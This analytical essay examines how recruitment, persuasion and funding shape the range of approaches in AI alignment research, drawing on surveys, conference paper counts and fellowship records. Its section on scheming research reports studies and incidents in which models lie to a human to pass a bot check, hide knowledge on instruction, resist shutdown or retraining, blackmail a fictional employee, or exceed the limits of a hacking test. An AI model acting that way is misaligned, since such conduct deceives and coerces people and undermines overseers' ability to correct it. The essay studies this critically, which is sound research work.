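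The same funder supports several stages of a career. Coefficient Giving funds both MATS and Transformer. Transformer reports that METR has hired people who previously worked at Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours, and that funders and researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area are often friends or partners. Its sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith. In Holman and Bruner's model, though, a funder acting in good faith can still narrow a field's methods by steadily preferring some of them. Such a preference has more influence when funding comes from one main source, but these figures don't show that Coefficient Giving prefers some methods over others.

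### Deliberate persuasion

Some field-builders have wanted to persuade AI researchers on a huge scale. The stated aim of one proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum was to convince everyone. Its supporters would keep recruiting researchers away from making AI more capable until the alignment problem was solved. They would learn by trial and error which arguments worked in one-to-one conversations, and use the results to build an optimised curriculum for persuading people. Recruits would mentor later recruits, and the movement would try to make safety work more prestigious than other AI research.

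A forum commenter strongly advised against the plan in a detailed reply. More than 10,000 people attended a single machine-learning conference in 2019, so talking to the whole profession would take hundreds of thousands of hours. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. An organised effort to persuade researchers might also strike them as strange or unethical and make them dismiss the risk more firmly. One of the plan's supporters answered that fewer than 1,000 people were responsible for most progress in general AI capabilities, and that a campaign could focus on them.

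The critic also said that significant parts of the movement were already looking for talented students who shared the outlook of effective altruism and could contribute to alignment or governance. This is a fairly clear first-hand account of recruiters starting with people who were already sympathetic, but it comes from one person and predates much of the field's growth.

In a small pilot study of persuasive material, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading conferences in 2021, to read and rate introductions to AI safety. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports that they preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical material. They liked a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt best and a long report on power-seeking AI by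 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith least. A talk by Gates, who helped run the study, came second.

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, the researchers often objected in their comments to philosophical approaches, emphasis on fear and a focus on existential risk. They also wanted empirical evidence. A recruiter who followed these results would drop the arguments about catastrophe and present alignment as an engineering problem with measurable progress. That would probably bring in more people, but it would attract those who like experiments on current models and discourage those who prefer theory. The style of persuasion can therefore affect which approaches recruits choose, even if it doesn't change what they believe about the danger.

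Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and their interest in alignment. In a follow-up five to six months later, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This suggests that many researchers' opinions can change, though a change of opinion need not lead to a new career.

The clearest record of outreach to established researchers comes from Arkose, an organisation that spoke with 311 machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It emailed 200 to 500 people a week, inviting them to a call. The calls averaged 37 minutes and covered catastrophic risks from AI, research directions related to the person's expertise, and specific jobs or grants. Of those who gave feedback immediately afterwards, 78 percent said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety.

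Only 52 percent of the people who took the call gave feedback, so about 41 percent of all participants are known to have found it useful. Just 2.3 percent of the people Arkose contacted responded, so outreach aimed at a whole profession can end up selecting those who were already interested. Still, the participants were experienced researchers, and Arkose tried to connect their skills with alignment instead of teaching everyone the same project.

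Arkose closed because it couldn't get funding, though it applied to every major funder of this kind of work. The funders gave it little or no feedback, so their reasons are unknown. They may have doubted that the calls led to careers in alignment, or feared that clumsy outreach would put senior people off.

### Do sceptics disagree, or haven't they heard the arguments?

How much harm selection could do depends on why sceptics are unpersuaded. If they have never met the arguments, explaining the arguments to them would bring in many kinds of people and leave the field as varied as before. But some sceptics may have considered and rejected the arguments for reasons that affect how they would do research. A field that admits only the persuaded would then lose those reasons along with the people who hold them.

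In Field's survey of AI experts, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. They may have been unconcerned because they lacked information, or they may have had little reason to study a danger they already thought was far-fetched. Lack of exposure can't explain the doubts of the prominent researchers who remained unconvinced after dozens of hours.

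Field also found that the surveyed experts fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool might work on specifications, testing and reliability, while someone who thinks of it as an agent might look for hidden goals or design ways to contain it. If selection by belief removes the first group, it probably removes some approaches too. Field didn't ask the experts what they would work on, so this is a guess.

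At the same time, 78 percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A field that required only this general concern of newcomers would exclude few people. Experts who answer a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than those who ignore it, so the true figure could be lower. How much selection narrows the field therefore depends heavily on whether recruiters require general concern or agreement with a particular account of the danger.

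### The case for recruiting people who are worried

A field that studies a danger has good reasons to want people who take that danger seriously. Alignment researchers learn skills that could also get them company jobs making AI more powerful. If a fellowship trained people regardless of their motives, many of them might leave for such jobs, which is presumably why MATS asks for more than interest in an AI career. Worried people may also be more willing to spend years on a problem that brings little recognition.

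Relying on acquaintances saves time, which is scarce in the field, as Alex Altair found when he vetted applicants for his research team. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, and according to Transformer, one common reason was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. If that is true, they lose little in the short run by ignoring outsiders, but doing so also means that few outsiders will find the mistakes they all share.

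People who think alignment research is pointless have little reason to apply for a fellowship in it, so even a neutral programme would admit few of them. The small number of sceptics in the field therefore doesn't prove that anyone rejected them.

These arguments justify asking that recruits be concerned about AI, but they are a weaker defence of asking for a particular ranking of risks. An applicant who is very worried about AI could get a low score for ranking the dangers differently from the reference list. That applicant would have the desired motivation and a view that the field might otherwise lack.

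Worried researchers may also misread evidence. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with studies of language in apes from about fifty years ago. They warn that people already concerned about rogue behaviour may be too ready to see it in ambiguous results, especially when a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers. They consider scheming a serious risk and want stricter research on it. Including a few colleagues who expect the opposite result would make that research somewhat stricter.

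### Entry through ordinary jobs and degrees

Persuasion matters less now that many people already want to do this work. Saphra told Transformer that AI safety has become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have no trouble finding students. Transformer reports that applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold in three years. More recent growth has been slower. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* records 1,184 completed applications for its sixth cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026.

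AI companies also move their own engineers into safety work. The hiring managers MATS interviewed distinguished researchers who test new safety ideas from engineers who build those ideas into products. Companies fill many of the engineering jobs with existing staff, who know the systems and production standards. These engineers do not need to be introduced to the arguments about AI risk, but their employer then decides most of what they work on.

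If most newcomers enter in these ways, recruitment by persuasion explains less of what the field looks like. But ordinary incentives can narrow a field too. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe explained the rush of academics into mechanistic interpretability in practical terms: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." These motives drew people towards the same approach without depending on a belief about catastrophe.

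High demand for places also gives selectors more freedom. When few people wanted to work on alignment, a programme that turned away everyone with unusual views might not have filled its cohort. MATS now has about 17 applicants for each offer, so it could fill a cohort entirely with people who share its mentors' outlook, or choose a much more varied one.

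## How varied alignment research is today

Conference papers are the fullest public record of what AI safety researchers work on. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how the field treats harm to Black people, used language models to classify 69,290 papers by their titles and abstracts. The papers were accepted by ten large conferences between 2020 and 2025, and 2,182 were classified as safety papers. Silva's safety category covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems, which is close to alignment research but also includes defences against deliberate misuse.

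| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Eleven other topics | 109 | 5.0% |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find how it fails, and alignment training means training it to behave as intended. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals.

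The squares of all 19 shares add up to 0.204, so the effective number of approaches is 1/0.204, or about 4.9. The three largest topics almost entirely determine this number, which would rise only to 5.2 even if every other paper had its own topic.

Whether 4.9 is low depends on the list of topics. Silva also sorted 4,226 papers on AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, into 20 topics. Their effective number is 7.3, which makes ethics look more varied than safety. When Silva combines the topics into seven broad groups for each field, safety looks slightly more varied, with 4.1 to ethics' 3.7. Splitting interpretability into two equal topics would also raise safety's original figure from 4.9 to 7.0. That split might be reasonable, since tracing a network's circuits and training a detector for false statements are quite different projects.

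Most of the safety papers also measure success in the same way. About 94 percent rely on automated metrics, compared with 69 percent of the ethics papers. Only about 1 percent of the safety papers study people, and even fewer draw on systems in use. Since an approach includes how it measures success, the 19 topics may be less distinct than their names suggest. If automated scores turn out to predict advanced systems' behavior poorly, work on most of the topics will suffer.

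By this measure, the field became more varied as it grew. The conferences accepted only 34 safety papers in 2020, and 19 of them belonged to the interpretability group. The effective number of groups that year was therefore at most 2.9, no matter how the other 15 papers were divided among the remaining six groups. For the whole period the effective number is 4.1, and more than half of the period's papers date from 2025. The increase came from work on attacking, training and testing language models.

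The number of safety papers increased 38-fold from 2020 to 2025, but this growth added almost nothing to theoretical work. Agent foundations went from six papers to seven or eight, and its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent. In principle, growth can add people to neglected approaches even as their share falls.

### What the conferences leave out

Silva's count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and forum posts. It probably undercounts research on misbehaving AI systems the most. Only 14 of the papers are about scheming, and only two are about control, meaning measures that limit the damage a misaligned model can do. But Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, reviewed the main studies of scheming and found none that had been through formal peer review. Much of this work first appears in blog posts and on social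 media.

Counting papers also doesn't measure effort. One paper may take a student a summer, while another may take a company team a year. Anthropic's risk reports, and METR's review of one of them, took specialists' time but wouldn't be included in the count. If companies spend heavily on control and oversight without publishing at conferences, the field is more varied than the table suggests. If their unpublished work is mostly alignment training, the field could be less varied.

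A second language model agreed with the first on the broad group for 85 percent of papers, so that part of the classification is fairly dependable. After correcting for chance, the models agreed less well on whether safety was one of a paper's main aims. The share of papers in each group is therefore more trustworthy than the totals.

### Collaboration between safety and ethics

Alignment researchers could get new ideas from neighbouring fields even if their own field is narrow. Two studies have measured how much contact alignment research has with AI ethics, the obvious neighbouring field.

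Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled papers by their vocabulary and authors by their papers, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. By their measure of homophily, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Random pairing among the 1,233 authors who wrote only on safety and the 1,003 who wrote only on ethics would have given about 51 percent.

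Most connections between the fields come from a few people and papers. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of these connections. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 85.8 percent, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7 percent.

People mostly write papers with colleagues and students, though, so almost any two specialties would show some separation. Roytburg and Miller don't compare this gap with the one between other specialties, such as computer vision and robotics. The two groups are distinct, but many researchers have at least touched on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller classify 51 percent of the authors in their network as mixed because these authors' papers used vocabulary from both fields.

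In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. Their 3,555 papers include preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers, which cover some of the work that conference counts miss. They used a language model to score how seriously each safety or ethics paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4 percent of papers as disengaged, meaning they scored low on both. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

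Disengagement between safety and ethics research is often harmless, since somebody testing a robot's response to noisy data has no particular reason to discuss disputes between the two fields. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found problems that both fields study separately, including how to interpret models, design sound benchmarks and learn what people value. On these problems, each field has made criticisms that would be useful to the other. Ethics researchers have objected to benchmarks that don't define what they measure, and safety researchers have found that a supposed lie detector may respond to something as simple as the word "not".

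Separation can also protect variety, as it did for the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment with virtual remedies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that merging the communities could weaken independent lines of inquiry. In the experiment, however, the separated pairs eventually visited one another. Fields that seldom cite each other keep their variety but gain little from each other's work.

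### How the definition changes the answer

All these figures depend on which work counts as safety. Silva matched 4,317 papers with Roytburg and Miller's data and compared the labels. The labels mostly matched for ethics, but of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva's first screening put only 27 percent under safety, with 31 percent under reliability and 32 percent under general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes topics such as making models robust to unusual data, whether or not the models are highly capable.

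Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue for a much broader definition of AI safety in *What Is AI Safety?* Under their "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but don't apply it in practice. The definition would include research on bias, privacy, misinformation, the use of artists' work without consent and private concentrations of power.

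Pooling the safety and ethics papers in Silva's data gives 6,408 papers on 39 topics. The effective number of topics is about 12, compared with 4.9 for safety alone. This difference comes only from how the field is defined, so people who disagree about whether it is narrow may be looking at the same papers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main argument is the practical one that a field's border influences what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments consult as experts. They want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, regardless of which community it comes from. Silva describes a case where this would help. Several studies found that methods for making models less toxic, such as hate-speech filters and alignment training, work badly for some racial groups, especially speakers of African American English. These are faults in safety methods, but the researchers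 who found them presented their work as ethics research, so safety researchers may not see it.

The wider definition is less useful for judging whether alignment research puts too much effort into a few approaches. A hundred papers on fair lending don't add a new way to keep an advanced AI system under human control. The narrow count is more relevant to the worry that every approach to that problem could fail together, provided it includes people working on the problem outside the safety community.

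### What researchers believe

Alignment researchers' beliefs appear to vary more than their research topics do. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers. According to AE Studio, which ran the survey, fewer than one in ten thought current methods would solve alignment before AGI arrives. AE Studio does alignment research itself and favours trying neglected approaches, so the result supports its position, but question wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large majority.

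The respondents generally didn't think that alignment research and AI capabilities research are mutually exclusive, but they wrongly expected their colleagues to think so. Newcomers to such a field may conform to a view that few researchers hold.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, is based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. It reports "more opposition to these standard views than I expected". Seven interviewees thought the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or a collapse of trust in institutions. Asked about the community's mistakes, interviewees often mentioned insularity,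 too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical argument.

The interviewer sought a range of opinions, which probably exaggerates the disagreement. But everyone interviewed accepted to some degree that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, which probably has the opposite effect. The interviews therefore show that people who share the field's basic concern can disagree about a lot, but they don't show how common each opinion is.

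There is little newer evidence. Field's 2025 survey reached only about ten safety researchers. Polls at invitation-only meetings can be misleading, because organisers may choose guests partly for their outlook. A critic of one such poll complained that guests had read memos by central figures in the community before the poll, and that the organisers then presented the guests' agreement as the opinion of the field's leaders.

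Practice looks more uniform than beliefs where the two can be compared. The 11 people who gave a clear answer about human-level AI split seven to four, which gives an effective number of 1.9 views out of a possible 2. Most growth in safety papers since 2020 has been in work on language models. Two of the seven explained that someone might study these models whatever they expect, because researchers can experiment on today's language models but not on a kind of system that nobody has invented.

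This weakens the approach link, the claim that people's beliefs determine which approaches they choose. Researchers who disagree about the future may do similar work because they all have access to the same systems. Some link remains, however. Interpretability was the most popular research direction in the interviews, with six people in favour and two against, and it's also the largest topic in Silva's count.

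### Scheming and the ape-language studies

A shared background could also affect how researchers interpret results. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird", which admirers took for an invented phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded every exchange with the trainers, analysed the signs statistically, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. One 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

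Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in much of the scheming research. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in exaggerated terms. For example, GPT-4 became famous for lying to a human worker to get past a test meant to block bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing for the model. In another study, models hid their knowledge of dangerous subjects after being told to, which may show only that models follow instructions.

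They also suggest a test for claims that models resist being shut down. In some shutdown experiments, researchers tell a model both to finish a task and to let itself be switched off, and it sometimes keeps working. For comparison, a researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much about desserts, its wavering over shutdown is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

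If Summerfield and colleagues are right that worry and close ties between authors encourage over-interpretation, then selecting worried people has affected both what the field studies and how it interprets its evidence.

Several of the researchers criticised by Summerfield and colleagues replied. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the lead author of a study in which a model changed its behaviour to avoid retraining. He felt that his work had been lumped in with weaker studies, though Summerfield and colleagues had praised its control condition. Aengus Lynch, who led an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, said that the team had closed off the harmless options in order to show people what the risk looks like. Evan Hubinger, a co-author, said that they had made it very clear that the set-up was artificial.

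Hubinger accepted many of the points about anecdotes and controls, but argued that a single example can prove that a failure is possible. He also defended describing models as having beliefs and goals, arguing that a model may act out a character that has them. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study, agreed that machine-learning researchers need more training in experimental design, but said the field also needs faster, less rigorous work because AI changes so quickly.

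The case is weak evidence that shared beliefs bias how researchers interpret results. Summerfield and colleagues give no figures for the overlap between authors, and they don't compare how worried and unworried researchers interpret the same results. The weaknesses also aren't confined to research on scheming. Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, helped review 445 AI evaluations on many subjects, and Transformer reports that the review found similar faults, including undefined concepts and claims that went beyond the evidence. Poor training in experimental design would explain faults across all these subjects, while worry about AI takeover would not.

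Later work also suggests that errors in measuring scheming don't all support those who worry about it. The LessWrong post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports that quick automated measures of scheming are unreliable in ways that a person can detect only by reading the full record of what the model did. Researchers who wanted to find scheming would probably overstate it more often than they understated it.

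Better evidence of misbehaviour has also appeared since the critique. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its hacking test, and the consequences were real, not invented by researchers. However, the incident doesn't settle whether the model was scheming.

A direct test would be to give the same records to people with different views about AI risk, without telling them which study the records came from. If worried readers saw scheming more often than other readers did, and more often than a careful analysis supported, their shared background would be a likely cause. If readers with training in psychology gave similar answers whatever they thought about AI risk, the field would gain more by recruiting psychologists than by recruiting sceptics.

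### Why researchers work on the same topics

Recruitment is only one possible cause of the concentration in Silva's table, and the timing is a poor fit for that explanation. Courses and retreats multiplied in 2022 and 2023. If they had been narrowing the field, its effective number of approaches should have fallen afterwards, but in the pooled figures it appears to have been higher in later years than in 2020. Recruitment might still have kept the number lower than it would otherwise have been.

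The programmes are also small compared with the literature. The conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025, and the 120 fellows in MATS's largest cohort would account for less than a tenth of that total if each wrote one paper in a year. Silva also counts any interpretability paper that gives general insight into how models reason as a safety paper, and many people write such papers out of curiosity about neural networks. Fellowship alumni may still have disproportionate influence if they go on to supervise students or choose what others work on.

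The availability of language models explains the shift in topics better than recruitment does. Research on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chatbots that anyone could test. Ethics researchers, who come from a different community, turned to the same systems. In Silva's data, the number of papers about race and generative models rose from one in 2020 to 37 in 2025. Since the two fields have different recruits, their move in the same direction probably has a shared cause.

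Computing costs may also push researchers towards the same topics. A student can look for circuits in a small open model on a university's computers, but can't easily test whether a company's best unreleased model would sabotage its own supervision. Conference reviewers may add to this if they prefer results with a clear score.

Funding could have a similar influence, as Dan Hendrycks claims it did for interpretability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that money may be a main cause of open hostility between AI safety and AI ethics, and that the disciplines each field draws on may cause some of the tension, but they measured neither effect.

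Researchers may also converge because the evidence justifies it. Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* describes evaluations as a way to direct scarce people and money to the most serious threats. If a sound test shows that models often scheme, more people should study scheming. But if the test exaggerates how often they do, it draws people away from other threats. Mayne expects alarming demonstrations to bring in more resources than they misdirect, but says the new money tends to move only slowly from one threat to another.

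Given the AE Studio survey, good evidence probably doesn't explain all of the concentration. If over nine tenths of researchers doubt that current methods will be enough, most of them aren't using those methods out of confidence in the outcome. They may still be right that nothing better is available.

### Data that would isolate recruitment

To separate the effect of recruitment from that of these other causes, researchers would have to compare people who entered the field under different selection rules but worked at the same time, with similar funding and access to models. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

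MATS has data on how applicants for summer 2026 ranked the risks from AI and which projects they applied for. Comparing the project choices of applicants with high and low scores on that ranking would directly test whether views on risk are linked to choice of approach, before selection or mentors could affect the result. MATS has instead used the scores to analyze who reached the shortlist.

MATS changed its selection rule when it switched to central review in summer 2026. Anyone could compare what fellows from before and after the switch go on to publish, though few papers by the summer 2026 fellows will have appeared at conferences yet. This comparison couldn't separate the effect of the new rule from the effects of changes in mentors, models and grants. It would be easier to match lists of fellowship alumni to the papers Silva classified. That would show whether alumni write on a narrower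 range of topics than other safety researchers in the same year, but not whether selection, mentoring or self-selection caused any difference.

Random assignment would be a better test. A programme could fill 60 places by its usual criteria and another 60 at random from all applicants who meet the same standard of skill, then record what each group works on two years later. If 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second chose the most popular approach, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A difference between 40 and 30 percent could easily be due to chance, so detecting a modest effect would take several cohorts.

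## Recruitment and funding practices that keep approaches varied

Two programmes have tried to widen the range of alignment research by changing who enters it. Refine ran once, in London in 2022, at the AI company Conjecture. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has run fellowships since 2022, and the organisation behind them is now called Principles of Intelligence.

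### Refine

Refine was a three-month paid fellowship in conceptual alignment research, which relies mainly on argument and theory. Its organiser wanted people who would develop radically different agendas of their own, whereas other programmes placed newcomers under researchers who already had an agenda.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants met that aim. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was developing an idea, one had turned to field-building, and one needed more training. The participants did publish about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several established researchers thought they had come to understand the problem well.

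The organiser partly blamed advertising. Refine had advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), so its applicants were alike in many ways, and there was no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. The organiser also thought such a programme should select harder for certain traits, including eagerness to start conceptual alignment work at once. But people that eager have usually absorbed the field's arguments already, so a programme that requires this eagerness will probably keep recruiting from the same circles.

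Conjecture didn't run Refine again. The organiser had come to doubt the aim, because training others to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. That makes more sense for a field with decades ahead of it than for one with a few years.

### PIBBSS

PIBBSS pairs researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society with mentors from alignment. Its 20 fellows in 2022 included about five philosophers, four physicists or complex-systems researchers, four brain and cognitive scientists, three biologists and two economists. The effective number of disciplines, calculated in the same way as the effective number of approaches, was about 5.6.

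The organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress, and that the fellowship had a significant effect on 12, many of whom had known little about AI risk. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey said that mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. Nobody compared the fellows with similar people who didn't take part, so these figures show that the programme was workable but don't measure its effect.

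In 2022, PIBBSS had trouble attracting people from legal and political theory, institutional economics and sociology. Nora and Dusan report in *Retrospective* that the 2023 fellowship again had more success with neuroscience and evolutionary theory than with the study of social systems. One exception was an assistant professor of law, who published a paper on using liability law to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

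Outsiders face several obstacles. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* describes newcomers who wrongly assume that they need advanced mathematics or a background in machine learning, and who can't get feedback because they don't know anyone in the field. Career advice that lists only existing research agendas can strengthen that assumption. PIBBSS found that fellows often aimed for journal-style papers, which universities reward, when a quick forum post would have reached alignment researchers sooner. Fellows who knew little about machine learning struggled to apply their ideas to current AI systems.

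Researchers with unusual backgrounds also didn't always take unusual approaches. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 fellowship lists a biomedical researcher who studied sparse autoencoders, a standard tool of interpretability, and a mathematician who extended singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that other alignment researchers were already pursuing. One mentor praised a result by the standards of mechanistic interpretability, the field's largest topic, calling it "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". Other fellows did less familiar work, such as studying how cooperation evolves among language models. PIBBSS said it planned to balance its research directions better in future.

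The move towards existing topics is understandable, since the mentors, tools and jobs are there. It also leaves room for some variety. The biomedical researcher, for example, found that the features inside a language model occur together in patterns that contradict a common assumption that they occur independently.

The fellowship has continued, and PIBBSS counts more than 73 alumni. In its call for a cohort of about 20 in Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027, it also lists linguistics, media studies and the humanities. At $3,000 a month, three months of stipends for 20 people cost $180,000. Housing, meals, flights and staff are extra, and running the 2023 fellowship took the equivalent of one and a half full-time organisers.

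### Public money for other disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is larger and funds researchers where they already work. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

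UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The total funding had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, and the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to make the results of AI training more predictable.

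The projects are too recent to show whether any of these ideas work, but they do show that people in other disciplines will propose alignment research when someone offers to pay for it. Refine had five participants, none of them sociologists, while the Alignment Project received enough applications to turn away more than 700.

Outsiders also need to know that the money will last. UK AISI first said that another round would open in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme that year as unlikely. An economist who has spent six months learning about alignment may go back to economics if there is little prospect of a second grant.

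Other programmes aim at particular disciplines. *Funded projects*, from the British research agency ARIA, lists teams in category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification and the social side of technology that work for its Safeguarded AI programme. Iliad's *Announcement* describes a 2026 course and fellowship in technical alignment. Iliad runs the fellowship jointly with Principles of Intelligence.

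### Judging skill without asking for agreement

The Alignment Project assessed proposals for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. None of these criteria concerns applicants' beliefs about catastrophe, so an economist with a good idea about incentives can win a grant without having a view on extinction risk.

This practice affects who is selected, so it can widen the range of approaches only if people's beliefs are related to the research they prefer.

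The main difficulty with selecting applicants for skill rather than agreement is that skill takes longer to check, especially in an unfamiliar discipline. UK AISI helped each shortlisted applicant improve their plan, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. A small fellowship doesn't have the resources to do that for every applicant.

A programme can also ask for motivation without asking for agreement on the details. PIBBSS wants fellows who are "motivated to make AI safe and beneficial", which leaves them free to disagree about what the danger is. No programme seems to have compared recruits chosen in these different ways.

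### Teaching the objections

Courses can present the best objections to the case for AI risk alongside the arguments for it, and do the same for each alignment approach. Recruits then learn the objections to their teachers' views as well as the arguments for them. In the version of the Akerlof–Michaillat model where students sometimes defect from their mentor's school of thought, a low defection rate was enough for a minority approach to survive.

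Refine's organiser reached a similar view from experience and recommended that future programmes start by finding as many flaws as possible in existing models of alignment. The extra readings take little effort to add, but a course that gives objections serious attention will lose some people it would otherwise have persuaded.

How a course handles the objections probably matters a lot. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion experiments found that messages which raise and rebut objections persuade slightly better than one-sided messages, while those which raise objections without rebutting them persuade slightly worse. A course that answers every objection may therefore produce more agreement than one that leaves the objections out. To preserve disagreement, organisers could ask someone who holds an objection to teach the session on it.

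### Evaluators from different schools

A funder can protect an unpopular approach by changing who judges it. In the hiring model, an approach's survival depends on its share of the evaluators. A funder can raise that share by choosing different evaluators, without changing anyone's mind. Reviewers of neuroscience papers were more lenient towards people close to them in the co-authorship network, so an approach is at a disadvantage if no reviewer is close to the people working on it.

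The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his giving, tried something like this in 2025. Six evaluators worked in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track and three in a Fairness Track. Each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator. A simulated evaluator, the average of all twelve, also made recommendations. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the results.

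| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $289,000 |

Averaging evaluators' opinions before deciding can eliminate projects that a few of them value highly. Nearly all of PIBBSS's money came from three of the twelve evaluators, and it would have received nothing if all twelve opinions had been averaged. Nearly a third of the listed recommendations included no money from the Main Track.

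However, the figures overstate how much the evaluators disagreed. They discussed applications with one another, and those in the Main Track may have recommended little funding for PIBBSS because they expected others to fund it. The tracks also represent different values rather than different schools of alignment research, so a funder who wanted to keep approaches varied would have to choose evaluators by approach. Adding evaluators mostly takes more expert time, since each one has to read many of the same applications.

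### A reserved share

Funders can reserve some of their money, and fellowships some of their places, for approaches that currently look less promising. In a bandit problem, a gambler who usually picks the best-looking option but occasionally tries another will reliably find the best one while choosing well most of the time. A field can do the same by keeping a few people on the approaches that look less promising, so nobody has to switch back and forth.

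Suppose the leading approach succeeds in 60 percent of projects and a neglected one, on current evidence, in 40 percent. Giving the neglected approach a tenth of the effort for a year lowers the average success rate from 60 to 58 percent. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that the neglected approach's true success rate is 80 percent, that a year is enough to find out, and that everyone would then switch. The expected gain is 0.1 × (80 − 60), or 2 percentage points, in each later year. This makes up for the initial loss if the field has one more year to use what it learned.

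The funding achieves little if the problem is too hard to settle in a year or if nobody would switch approaches. When an approach keeps failing fair tests, the funder should reduce its share of the funding and try another.

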